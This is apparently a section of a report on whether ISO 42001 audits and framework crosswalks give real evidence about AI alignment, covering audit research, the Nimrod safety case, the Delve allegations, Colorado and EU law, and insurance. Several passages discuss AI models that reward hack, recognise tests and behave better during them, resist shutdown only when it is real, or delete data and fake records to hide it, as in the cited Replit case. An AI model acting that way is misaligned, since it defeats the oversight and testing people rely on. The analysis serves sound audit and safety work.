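Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with. Plants in both halves of the experiment knew the audit dates in advance and could have run their filters or turned down their boilers just for the day. Unannounced visits are a good way to prevent this, but a model can recognise a test from its content even without notice. The closest equivalent for a model is to examine a random sample of its real work, which an outsider can do only if the company keeps the logs and hands them over. Even such a sample may not expose a deceptively aligned model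 that has so far had no reason to misbehave.

Industrial plants and AI developers can also respond differently to a bad result. A plant can cheat on the day of an audit, but it has to pollute less to pass back-checks at unpredictable times. A developer can train its model on cases like those in the test, which Kutasov and colleagues found can improve the score without improving the model's wider behaviour. If auditors became better at reporting test results, some developers might respond by training for the tests.

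A study of ISO 42001 like the OHSAS 18001 study would need measurements of models' behaviour before and after certification, from certified companies and similar uncertified ones, on tests that the developers hadn't trained for. Viswanathan and colleagues had 21 years of certification records, whereas ISO 42001 has existed for three years, during which most companies have probably replaced their models more than once. Researchers who found an improvement would have to work out how much of it came from the newer models.

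Many certified companies also build their products on another developer's model. Two retailers whose agents run on the same model would share many of its alignment failures, whether or not they were certified. Certification could still affect how these companies limit their agents' permissions, check the agents' work and handle complaints, and a study could measure those effects fairly soon. To find out whether certification affects the goals a model learns, researchers would have to study the developers that train models. There are few such developers, and the more careful ones may well be the first to get certified.

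## How audits produce confidence without evidence

Honest, competent auditors can leave people more confident than the evidence justifies. Scholars of accounting, organisations and workplace safety have described several ways this happens, all of which apply to crosswalk rows that pair an alignment failure with a management control.

### Checking what is easy to check

The accounting scholar Michael Power offered one explanation in *The Audit Society* (1997). Organisations increasingly have to show outsiders that they are well run, so they produce procedures and records that an auditor can examine. Checking then shifts towards work that can be easily checked, which may not include the work that matters most.

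Suppose a retailer maps the risk of reward hacking in its refund agent to A.6.2.6, the ISO 42001 control on operation and monitoring. To find out whether the agent is reward hacking, the retailer needs someone to read closed tickets, call customers and argue about borderline cases. An auditor, however, can check in ten minutes whether the monitoring plan has an owner and a review date. After a few audits, the retailer may have an excellent plan but still have nobody reading tickets.

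Documents can dominate even an audit designed to prevent deaths. In *Preventing fatal accidents in construction through the management of barriers*, the client of two building projects audited 12 activities against checklists of safety measures. Of 144 items, 44 were unsatisfactory, 40 because of inadequate documentation and four because of physical conditions that the auditors could observe. According to the study, the checklists rely on documents where observation and interviews can't settle whether a measure is adequate. That's reasonable, since looking at a crane doesn't show when its brakes were last tested.

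But supplying the 40 documents would raise the score, the share of satisfactory items, from 69% to 97% even if nothing else on the sites changed. The sites would become safer only if producing the documents involved doing work that someone had skipped. *Clinical Audit of Transfusion Safety*, a study of hospital practice in Sudan, warns of this ambiguity because its documentation audits couldn't distinguish a check that staff had left out from one they had done but not recorded.

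### Following a policy that doesn't work

Organisation scholars use the word *decoupling* for a gap between an organisation's formal arrangements and what they are supposed to bring about. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two forms. In *policy–practice decoupling*, an organisation adopts a policy but doesn't follow it. In *means–ends decoupling*, it follows the policy, but the policy doesn't serve its purpose. They argue that means–ends decoupling has become the more common and consequential form, partly because outsiders now press organisations to do what their policies say.

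Suppose a crosswalk pairs reward hacking with the retailer's monthly performance review. Managers might skip the reviews, in which case practice doesn't follow policy. But even if they hold every review, the reviews don't serve their purpose when managers study a closure rate that the agent has learned to inflate.

Means–ends decoupling, in which a company follows a policy that doesn't achieve its goal, fits alignment controls better than policy–practice decoupling, in which the company doesn't follow the policy. Certification auditors look for policies that nobody follows, so a certified company should have fewer of them. But auditors are much less likely to discover that a policy is useless even when followed. Bromley and Powell also associate means–ends decoupling with activities whose effect on their goal is hard to see, which is true of most alignment work. For example, a retailer can't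 observe which goal its AI agent has learned in the way that a factory can count injuries.

Policy–practice decoupling still happens. For example, a developer in a hurry may skip a test that its own policy requires, and it is useful for an auditor to catch this. But stricter enforcement can't fix a bad measure, such as a misleading closure rate. It only ensures that managers review the rate on time.

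Auditing may also make matters worse. According to Bromley and Powell, organisations that try to monitor opaque activities develop more complex internal structures, keep reforming themselves and often divert resources from their core goals. After an embarrassing failure, the retailer might add a committee to oversee the monthly review and have the only employee who can investigate tickets write the committee's papers.

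### What readers believe the auditor did

The *audit expectation gap* is the difference between what auditors attest and what readers think auditors attest. Accounting researchers typically study it by asking auditors and people who rely on their reports to respond to the same statements about an auditor's job. Even in financial auditing, which is much older than AI auditing, auditors make a limited promise. The Audit Office of New South Wales' *Effectiveness of SafeWork NSW in exercising its compliance functions* (2024) describes financial audits as giving "reasonable assurance" that accounts are true and fair, so a reader who takes a clean audit as a guarantee against fraud expects more than the auditor promised.

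Crosswalks can widen the gap between what an audit checked and what readers think it checked. For example, a row may pair deceptive alignment with A.6.2.4, the control on verification and validation. The auditor may have confirmed only that the company defined its measures and followed its test procedure, but a reader may believe that someone tested the model for deception and that it passed. The auditor never said so and may never have seen the row, since a consultant or software company could have added "deceptive alignment" a year after the audit.

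A company's own directors can also misunderstand what its audits check. In *Audits, Culture, and the Reality of Workplace Safety*, an interview with Kell, Ben Hutchinson, a safety practitioner who researches audits, suggests asking the board what it thinks an audit does. If directors answer that auditors check compliance with the documented system, they are probably right. If they think auditors also test whether the system works, somebody should find out whether that's true.

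Companies can narrow the gap by asking auditors to do more or by telling readers to expect less, which is far cheaper. For example, a company could state under the A.6.2.4 row that nobody had tested the model for deception, although this might hurt sales.

### Activity that cannot reveal the problem

In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) describe safety activities that provide assurance even where it is unwarranted, because the activity couldn't have revealed the problem. They call this *probative blindness* ("probative" means able to prove something) and find examples both in accidents, with hindsight, and in everyday safety work.

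A crosswalk might pair the retailer's shutdown rehearsal with the risk that an agent resists being switched off. Every quarter, an engineer stops a cooperative agent. After four successful rehearsals, managers feel surer that they could stop a resistant one. But all four rehearsals would have gone just as well if the agent would resist only when it expected a real and permanent shutdown. The rehearsals test the switch but can't detect the resistance named in the crosswalk.

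Weak evidence does little harm if people treat it as weak. In the earlier invented example, conforming records justified lowering the chance of an alignment failure from 20% to 19.7%. A manager who reads the same records and concludes that the chance is 5% is almost 15 percentage points more confident than the evidence justifies.

Formal risk scoring can have the same effect. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (2017), a paper on when expert judgements of safety risk are valid, Rae and Alexander observe that using experts, collecting several opinions and combining them with a formal technique all increase subjective confidence in a safety analysis. Suppose five managers put the chance of deceptive alignment at 1%, 1%, 2%, 2% and 4%. The average of 2% looks more solid in a risk register than any one guess, but if none of the five has evidence about the model's aims, averaging doesn't create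 any. An auditor who checks the register will still find a documented method and a correct calculation.

### Auditing the plan instead of the hazard

*Audit masquerade* (2024), by Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, argues that audits can provide comfort instead of treating serious safety problems. Hutchinson told Kell that in his first study of audits, based on internal reports from one large and complex organisation, auditors were very good at establishing whether a plan existed and had been signed recently. The assumption that they were also testing whether critical systems worked needed checking. The improvements auditors recommended were often superficial.

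The auditors nearly always assessed hazards through proxies, such as the vehicle management plan for the risk of a vehicle crushing someone, or the permit for working at height for the risk of a fall. Even audits of the most important controls almost never described how people and machinery actually moved around each other. An auditor who finds an unsigned vehicle plan can ask for a signature, and the company can then close the corrective action without anyone driving differently.

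A crosswalk substitutes a control for the risk before the audit begins. If a row pairs goal misgeneralisation with an impact assessment, the auditor checks the assessment. The auditor may find that it has no review date, and the company then adds one. Nobody has checked the risk listed in the row, which is how the company's AI refund agent treats customers unlike those in its training data.

Hutchinson doesn't claim that audits everywhere work this way, and some auditors have told him that watching people work is the job of inspectors. That's a fair answer if somebody does inspect the work and readers know the difference. Research on audits is thin. IWH's *Occupational health and safety management audit instruments*, a literature review finished in 2005, found little published information on how reliable or valid such audits were. In a later study, Hutchinson searched thousands of accident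 investigations and found only 58 that directly mentioned audits. He notes that audits may have played no part in the other accidents, or that investigators may not have thought to ask about them.

In one set of interviews, auditors criticised their own work and called some visits "safety theatre". Companies tidied up, chose what the auditor would see and sometimes stopped work for the day. With perhaps two days on site and little knowledge of the work, auditors sometimes accepted that a requirement was technically met while suspecting that something was wrong. An audit of an AI company could be misleading even if the company were entirely open, because a model that detects a test may behave better during it than in normal use.

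Drawing on *Audit masquerade*, Wassenaar (2024) recommends in *Twice as likely to die* that auditors observe and talk to groups of workers to check whether they do the work as the documents describe. For the refund agent, auditors would compare a sample of its decisions with the written refund policy.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died, according to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The defence secretary asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. His review, published in October 2009, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, the review found that design flaws introduced in 1969,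 1979 and 1989 all played a crucial part, and that earlier incidents should have served as a warning.

The Nimrod had a safety case, a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The Haddon-Cave Review, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, says a safety case is meant to "identify, classify and mitigate" potentially catastrophic hazards before they cause an accident. Anyone who knew the Nimrod's safety case was complete could therefore reasonably have believed that engineers had looked for ways the aircraft might catch fire and dealt with them.

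The defence company BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. QinetiQ, another defence company, was the independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000. It missed the fire risks from a hot-air duct and from the modification for air-to-air refuelling. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". His review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that proper skill, care and attention would have exposed both risks and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

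He attributed much of the failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. People who believe they already know the answer only have to write it up, so the safety case became a documentary exercise rather than an analytical one, as Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* puts it. An independent adviser who shares the assumption offers little protection against it.

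The 30 years were also weaker evidence than they seemed. The last of the three design flaws dated from 1989, so when work on the safety case began, the Nimrod had flown with all three for about 12 years at most. A dangerous aircraft can also easily have a clean record. Suppose a design flaw causes a fatal fire once in every 20,000 flights on average. A fleet would have about a 61% chance of completing 10,000 flights without such a fire. An AI company that cites a year without incidents relies on the same kind of record, and may have changed its model several times during that year.

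A crosswalk for the Nimrod might have paired "fuel fire" with "safety case". The mapping would have been sound, since Haddon-Cave considered the safety case the best opportunity to find the flaws. But the row would have described only what the safety case was for, and a reader could have mistaken that for a description of the work actually done.

The comparison with AI isn't exact. The Nimrod's fuel tank and hot pipe were physical objects, so careful engineers could have found the danger with methods they already had. Methods for detecting deceptive alignment are much weaker, so an equally careful search could fail to find it. AI companies may therefore have to deal with hazards that even a good safety case would miss.

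The government kept safety cases. In his statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, which included a new approach to safety cases, an independent airworthiness authority and a new structure of people responsible for safety. The review also named ten individuals at the ministry and the two companies, according to a news report archived by News Sniffer, *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*. Lord Cullen had already described safety cases as "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves" in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash.

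### What audits do achieve

Defenders of audits can reply that audits have purposes besides finding hidden hazards. People who expect an audit take more care, keep records they would otherwise have thrown away, and make decisions they had been putting off. The Audit Office of New South Wales calls the existence of financial audits "a constant stimulus" to the organisations it audits. The office has an interest in thinking so, but the study of American workplaces that found fewer injuries after safety certification supports a similar view.

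Kell's start-up sells a system for rewarding safe behaviour on building sites. Preparing for ISO 27001 certification took three months instead of the expected two, and he believes it greatly improved the company's information security. This is one founder's opinion, but it's plausible. An approaching audit might similarly force the retailer to decide who can switch off the refund agent on a Sunday.

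*Culture follows structure*, from HSSIB, the body that investigates patient safety in England, reports "transformative reductions in harm" in aviation, nuclear power and rail after formal safety management became a regulatory requirement. Technology in those industries improved too, so audits can't account for all of the reduction. HSSIB's version of safety management also includes honest checks that controls are working, which many audits don't provide.

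Hospitals offer more direct evidence. *Smart pumps and random safety audits in a Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* describes random checks of infusion pumps with software designed to help prevent drug errors. Results improved greatly from the first audit period to the second, and the researchers argue that such checks can detect unknown weaknesses as well as monitor known ones. Staff had recorded the drug's name in the safety software in only 46% of cases, but the researchers couldn't tell how many of the rest were mistakes, because some infusions, such as saline, weren't in the software's drug library. Still, the auditors were examining how staff used the pumps, which bears much more directly on patient safety than a policy on pumps does.

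In the Sudanese hospital, records of early monitoring and reports of transfusion reactions improved the most between two rounds of audit. The audits measured documentation, so patients may or may not have received better care. Better records are still valuable because doctors can't learn from a reaction nobody reported. AI companies also benefit from keeping records. Anthropic discovered an incident from January in transcripts it had kept for months.

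Critics of audits can also overstate their case. Wassenaar says in her subtitle that auditing has failed to improve workplace safety in New Zealand. A law passed in 2015 requires company directors there to verify that their safety arrangements comply, and many use audits to do it. Wassenaar shows that New Zealand workers were about twice as likely to die at work as Australians between 2016 and 2022. But New Zealand's rate fell over those years from 23.9 to 17.8 deaths per million people of working age. We can't tell from these figures what would have happened without audits, and Wassenaar herself asks for more research on the link.

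Hutchinson, who began studying audits after a bad experience with one, now thinks they probably bring a net benefit, though not necessarily the one people expect. This seems true of ISO 42001 audits too. An audited company is more likely to have someone responsible for reward hacking and a record of what that person did, but the person might still fail to notice reward hacking.

### Fraud and honest audits of the wrong thing

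In March 2026, an anonymous whistleblower called DeepDelver accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of selling certificates backed by very little evidence. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that the company promised to get customers through certification in days using AI agents, and claimed in January to have more than 1,000 customers. In *Delve*, DeepDelver describes a product made up mostly of "pre-populated forms that required you to click 'save'", and accuses the company of drafting auditors' conclusions in advance.

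IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the central allegations: that evidence for ISO 27001 and SOC 2 (a type of report on a company's security controls) was fabricated, and that audit firms rubber-stamped the results. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, denied the allegations, calling them "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance. The allegations concern information security, not ISO 42001.

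Organizations can use templates legitimately. For example, two retailers with similar AI agents could sensibly start from the same incident procedure. It is fraud for someone to record a test or meeting that never took place, or for an auditor to sign a conclusion without examining the evidence.

An honest audit can fail a buyer just as badly. NSF's *Internal audits aren’t catching what matters* describes a company that consistently passed its internal audits and had recently obtained an ISO certificate. US Food and Drug Administration inspectors then found a backlog of corrective actions, incomplete checks on suppliers and long-standing gaps in the review of data on products already in use. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone lied, but the auditors had looked at those areas narrowly and had concentrated on documents rather than on how well the activities worked. NSF sells audit services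 and gives no names, so the story is an illustration rather than strong evidence.

Repeating the audit would usually expose invented reviews, but genuine reviews of the wrong figure would pass again. If the retailer had made up its monthly reviews, a scrupulous second auditor would probably find that the meetings never happened, much as repeat checks exposed false readings in Gujarat.

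## Where laws, buyers and insurers rely on these mappings

A misleading crosswalk row does more harm once someone outside the company acts on it. A regulator may drop a case, a buyer may skip a test, or an insurer may charge too little. All three mostly rely on standards and certificates. A crosswalk becomes relevant when a company wants evidence gathered for one framework to count towards another.

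### Colorado's affirmative defence

In 2024, Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI systems that named both the AI RMF and ISO 42001 in an *affirmative defence*, which lets a company escape liability for a violation by proving further facts. According to IRMI, a publisher of insurance reference material, a company sued by the state's attorney general could use this defence if it proved that it had discovered and cured the violation through feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and that it was complying with a risk framework. One way to meet the second requirement was to follow the latest AI RMF together with ISO 42001.

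Dhiman summarises this as recognising the two frameworks as a basis for a defence, but leaves out the harder requirement of finding and fixing the violation. Suppose a lender's credit-scoring model unlawfully disadvantages some applicants. If the lender hadn't noticed by the time the attorney general sued, an ISO 42001 certificate wouldn't have given it a defence. The defence might have worked if the lender's testers had found the problem and fixed it.

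The requirement to follow a framework was weaker. The lender couldn't have produced an AI RMF certificate, so the obvious evidence would have been its ISO 42001 certificate and the crosswalk that NIST hosts. A court might have noticed the gap in the crosswalk's row on shutting down a system, or it might have accepted the crosswalk.

Colorado repealed the law weeks before its start date of 30 June 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2026), so no court will have to decide this question. The law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), had also offered developers a presumption that they had used reasonable care if they complied with its own duties and the attorney general's rules. The attorney general could have rebutted that presumption with evidence.

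The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by x.AI could delay it. The new law mentions neither NIST nor ISO 42001 and provides no defence for following a framework. Complying with it "is not a defense" to breaking another law. The attorney general must generally give a company 60 days to cure a violation if a cure seems possible, but can skip this if the violation was knowing or repeated.

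According to the legal news site Mondaq, the new law also drops mandatory risk management programmes and annual impact assessments, the parts of the old law closest to ISO 42001. The remaining requirements mostly concern individual decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and health care. If a lender's model contributes to a loan refusal, the lender has 30 days to explain the model's role. The applicant can then ask for a human review, which the lender must provide if commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the model, consider the primary evidence and "not default to the system output".

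A review like this could expose a wrong decision even if the lender's paperwork were perfect. But it depends on applicants asking, so a model that discourages people from complaining would be reviewed much less often. The law also requires developers to tell the companies using their systems about updates likely to affect the results. An ISO 42001 auditor might not hear about those updates for months. The retailer's refund agent would probably fall outside the law, because refunds aren't among the decisions it covers.

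In September 2025, the certification body Schellman and the consultancy RockCyber published an article on how ISO 42001 and the AI RMF could help organisations with Colorado's 2024 law (Schellman, 2025). The state's new law gives certificates no special weight, so companies that bought them with the old defence in mind have lost that benefit. The certificates are still valid, and the work behind them may still be useful.

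### The European presumption of conformity

The European Union's AI Act gives legal weight to *harmonised standards*, which European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. Under Article 40, if a company follows one, authorities presume that its AI system meets the requirements the standard covers. This *presumption of conformity* applies only to standards whose references the Union has published in its Official Journal.

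An ISO 42001 certificate doesn't confer this presumption, because ISO 42001 is an international standard, not a harmonised one. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (Pötsch, 2024) describes the standard as a good foundation for the risk and quality management the Act requires, but finds that it doesn't cover all the European rules. A company can reuse its ISO 42001 documents, but it has to show separately that they meet the Act's requirements.

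European standards bodies have been writing a separate quality-management standard for the Act. Their work on standards is late, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives this as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems. These now apply from two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include assessing creditworthiness
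- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under certain European safety laws

Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A lender that launches a credit-scoring model in 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting these rules.

Mistaking ISO 42001 for a harmonised standard could be expensive. Some manufacturers are allowed to assess their own products instead of hiring an outside body. When the product contains high-risk AI, they can do this only if they have applied harmonised standards, or specifications the Commission has adopted, that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems. A manufacturer that relied on its ISO 42001 certificate could find shortly before launch that it needed an outside assessment.

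A careless coverage claim can also lead to a fine. The Commission's AI Office supervises many systems built on general-purpose models where the same corporate group developed both the system and the model. Under the Digital Omnibus, a company can be fined just for giving the office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. If the office asked how a company had dealt with reward hacking and the company sent a crosswalk row, the reply could well be incomplete.

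Even a genuine presumption of conformity wouldn't show that a model has no alignment failures. The European Union lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that its rules for high-risk AI systems address, so a harmonised standard may require tests for it. Those tests could still miss failures if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

The Act may do more for alignment through its rules on suppliers. A company that builds a high-risk system on another developer's model must have a written agreement with the developer on what information and technical access it will receive. The lender could use this agreement to ask for test results on the model or permission to run its own tests, neither of which comes with an ISO 42001 certificate.

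Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under Articles 53 and 55. The Article 55 duties apply to models that pose systemic risk, and they address loss of control. A retailer's management system can't discharge these duties because they fall on the developer. Developers can rely on a code of practice that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but the Digital Omnibus states that these codes don't grant a presumption of conformity.

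### Courts and buyers

If an AI agent harms someone in the United States, the victim may sue for negligence. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a paper on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) expect courts to consult NIST's AI RMF rather than ISO 42001 when deciding what a reasonable company would have done. In cybersecurity cases, courts rarely refer to ISO 27001 and usually turn to NIST's framework, apparently because it is free and comes from a government body. A company with only an ISO 42001 certificate would therefore have a reason to show the court a crosswalk between ISO 42001 and the AI RMF.

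A certificate will almost never settle such a case. American courts weigh the cost of a further precaution against its benefit, using what lawyers call the Hand formula. Roughly, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is how much it lowers the probability of harm, and *L* is the size of the harm.

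Suppose there is a 20% chance that the retailer's agent has learned to reject valid claims, which would cost customers £500,000 in a year. A monthly check of closed tickets would prevent the harm in 60% of cases where the agent has this fault, lowering the probability of harm by 12 percentage points. *P* × *L* is therefore £60,000, more than the £18,000 a year that the check costs. On these invented figures, skipping the check is negligent whether or not the retailer holds a certificate.

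The records behind the certificate could still help the retailer. If they show that staff considered the check and why they rejected it, a court can assess those reasons. But records showing that a manager knew about the risk and did nothing could hurt the retailer's case.

Buyers have more freedom than courts in deciding what to accept. According to Dhiman, US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat the AI RMF as an expected baseline. Sellers encourage buyers to treat ISO 42001 similarly. Aventra, for example, promised that its certificate would let clients skip months of vendor review. Trout and colleagues want governments to consider recognising private standards in procurement requirements.

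There are good reasons for this. A small buyer can't audit every supplier, and a common requirement spares suppliers from answering a different questionnaire from each buyer. But the buyer still needs to test for itself how the agent treats its customers.

### How insurers use standards

Insurers have a stronger reason than certification bodies to care whether an AI system works, because they pay when it fails. Trout and colleagues argue that this incentive should lead insurers to find out which practices reduce harm and to turn away clients who don't follow them, but most of what they describe is a proposal. They estimate that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in older policies that didn't mention AI and whose premiums didn't account for the risk.

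Insurers may also be overconfident. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, while in a separate survey only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is a reason not to price a policy on a client's reassurances.

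A standard can help an underwriter decide quickly whether to offer cover and on what terms. The paper compares four standards, including STAR for AI, a certification scheme from the Cloud Security Alliance. The paper shows how they differ using the example of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

| | ISO 42001 | AI RMF | STAR for AI | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
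| Revisions | Probably every five years | Every few years | Unknown | Quarterly |
| Reliability tests | Required, with no benchmark | Recommended, with no benchmark | Required, with no benchmark | Systems have to reach set scores in quarterly tests |
| Hallucinations | Not mentioned; the closest control is A.6.2.4 | Named in the generative AI profile, with recommended safeguards | Included in a general control on checking outputs | Dedicated controls with specific safeguards and outside tests |

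Trout and two of his co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which develops AIUC-1. They disclose this and say they judged all four standards on the same points using only the published texts. They also list AIUC-1's drawbacks, including that it is more rigid and burdensome and changes often. Their co-authors from other organisations take no position on which standard is better.

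The most important difference is that AIUC-1 sets scores a system has to reach. The paper compares this to asking how quickly a car stops instead of whether it has brakes. An error rate is much more useful to an insurer than confirmation that a control exists.

But the comparison doesn't show how well any of the four would detect an alignment failure. Trout and colleagues classify hallucinations as reliability failures and put reward hacking and scheming in a separate category. Their example of an alignment failure is a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a production database after its user had told it to freeze all changes, and faked about 4,000 records to cover this up. A test that counts false statements in ordinary answers could easily miss an agent that would do this. AIUC-1 may have other tests that would catch such an agent, but a good score on hallucinations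 isn't evidence that it does.

Insurers can also use a certificate against the company that holds it. In cyber insurance, a lapsed or misrepresented ISO 27001 certificate can lead to a dispute over whether the insurer has to pay, and Trout and colleagues expect AI standards to provide similar grounds for refusing claims. If the retailer tells its insurer that its certificate covers the refund agent, when the scope includes only a pricing model, it could lose its cover when the agent causes harm.

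Exclusions create another gap. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms insurers have filed. AI-specific policies are available with limits of up to $50 million. But Trout and colleagues reasonably recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures in an underlying model, because three developers supply over 80% of the market and one defect could produce thousands of claims at once.

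This exclusion could remove cover for the same failures listed in a crosswalk row. If the refund agent learned to discourage customers while its developer was training the underlying model, the insurer could argue that the model caused the loss and refuse to pay. If the retailer's own instructions caused the behaviour, the policy might cover it. Trout and colleagues warn that it is often impossible to tell these causes apart without proper logs. The retailer could therefore have a certificate, an insurance policy and a crosswalk that all mention AI risk, and still bear the whole loss.

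### What a certificate should be worth to an insurer

Trout and colleagues propose a pricing formula in which the premium depends partly on the probability and severity of a loss. Applying it to the earlier invented example can help estimate the discount each kind of evidence justifies. The model in that example has a 20% chance of an alignment failure, so if the failure would cost the insurer £500,000, the expected loss is £100,000.

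| Evidence | Chance of failure | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | £100,000 |
| Conforming records | 19.7% | about £98,300 |
| Pass on a model test | 9.5% | about £47,600 |
| Pass on a test that faulty models usually recognise | 19.1% | about £95,700 |

On these figures, conforming records justify a discount of less than 2%, while a pass on a working test justifies a discount of more than 50%. An insurer that gave 20% off for a certificate alone would undercharge and would attract companies that found it cheaper to get a certificate than to fix their agents.

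The table may understate the value of management systems, because it assumes that every failure costs the same. A company that can withdraw a faulty agent in three days should lose less than one that takes three weeks. Incident procedures that halved the cost of each failure would halve the expected loss, even if they prevented no failures. An insurer could reasonably offer a discount for those procedures after checking that they work, for example by asking the retailer to stop its agent and restore the previous version.

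Trout and colleagues don't want underwriters to rely on a certificate alone either. They recommend regular tests under realistic conditions, attempts to break the system, and lower premiums for companies that give evaluators more access. They also note that two certified agents can carry very different risks if one trades shares and the other summarises documents.

### Should a certificate provide a legal defence?

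The best argument for a legal defence is that it gives companies a clear target. Without one, courts decide what counts as reasonable care case by case, after the harm, and a single ruling can change the standard for a whole industry. A company that knows which framework qualifies can appoint staff, write procedures and set a budget before anything goes wrong. The defence also gives an incentive to some companies that would otherwise do little.

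A legal defence can also encourage companies to look for failures. A company that tests its agent and finds reward hacking has created evidence that a plaintiff could use against it, so its lawyers may prefer that it doesn't test. Colorado's original defence countered this incentive because a company could use it only after finding and curing the violation.

A legislature risks rewarding companies for their records alone. Trout and colleagues warn that it could lock into law a standard that is premature, slow to change, easy to game or unrelated to actual risk. ISO 42001 is especially exposed to this problem if a legal defence depends only on certification, because companies write their own criteria. Customers harmed by an AI agent would then have to overcome a defence based on meeting minutes and signatures.

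One proposal they describe would attach the protection to products instead. A government would license independent organisations to audit AI products against technical standards, and could revoke their licences. A company whose product passed would be presumed to have met its duty of care. Developers could still train their models to pass the audit, but a regulator would at least have a reason to close an organisation whose approved products kept failing.

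Electrical safety is an encouraging precedent. American insurers helped to found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment. In 1996, it introduced a standard for devices that cut the power when they detect dangerous arcing, and the national electrical code required them from 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 a year in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though other improvements probably contributed. The precedent may not carry over to AI, because the laboratory tested the equipment itself, not the manufacturer's management system, and a circuit breaker doesn't change its behavior when it is being tested, as an AI model might.

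## How to write a coverage claim that holds

A regulator, buyer or insurer who relies on a crosswalk row usually can't ask its author what it meant, so the author has to put the answer in the row. Suppose the retailer's own crosswalk contains this one:

| Risk | ISO 42001 control | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | A.6.2.4, verification and validation | Covered |

Nobody could show that this row is wrong, because it doesn't state what anyone did or found. The seven steps below turn it into a claim that somebody could check. The result is about half a page, which is far too long for every row of a large crosswalk. An author can do this only for rows that readers might act on, and label the rest "related topic, no coverage claimed".

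### 1. Name the failure and how it arises

"Reward hacking" can mean that a model tampers with its own tests or that it talks customers out of complaining, and a check for one could easily miss the other. The author should therefore describe the behaviour as it would occur in the system concerned. For the retailer, the description would be that the refund agent closes tickets without settling the customer's dispute.

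The cause belongs in the row too, if the author knows it. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* lists each risk separately from the mechanisms that produce it, because the same result can be worse under one mechanism than another. Suppose a model reveals personal data in 40% of trials. This gets the worst severity rating if the model memorised the data in training, where the threshold is 30%. The threshold rises to 60% if a user typed the data into the conversation, because that user had some awareness of the exposure.

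The retailer can check its own instructions to the agent for a line about closing tickets quickly, but it can't see how the developer rewarded the underlying model. If the instructions look harmless, writing "cause unknown" is more useful than guessing, because a guess might send a reader looking for evidence in the wrong place.

People writing coverage claims often copy a risk's name from somebody else's list and never consider failures that aren't on it. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends *open-ended red teaming*, in which people try to make a system fail without working from a fixed list of risks. At the retailer, a few staff could do this by posing as difficult customers for a day.

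### 2. State the relation to the clause

The measures a company defines under A.6.2.4 may or may not include one that checks for reward hacking. A coverage claim should therefore link the clause to the measure, and address the measure's effect on reward hacking separately.

Scarfone and colleagues' vocabulary works well for coverage claims. If the retailer compares closed tickets with receipts before releasing a new version of the agent, that check "supports" A.6.2.4 as an example of how to carry it out. "Integral to" would be wrong, because the retailer could satisfy the control with a different test. Phrases such as "aligned with" are best avoided, since a reader could take them to mean any of these relations.

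### 3. Say what the control does about the failure

A control can make a failure less likely, reveal it, limit the harm, or leave a record that helps someone investigate. The retailer might rewrite its instructions to the agent, check closed tickets, cap the refunds the agent can make without approval, and keep logs. The cap limits losses from refunds the agent should have refused, but it doesn't help a customer whose valid claim the agent rejects. Whoever writes a row citing the cap has to specify which of these problems the row covers.

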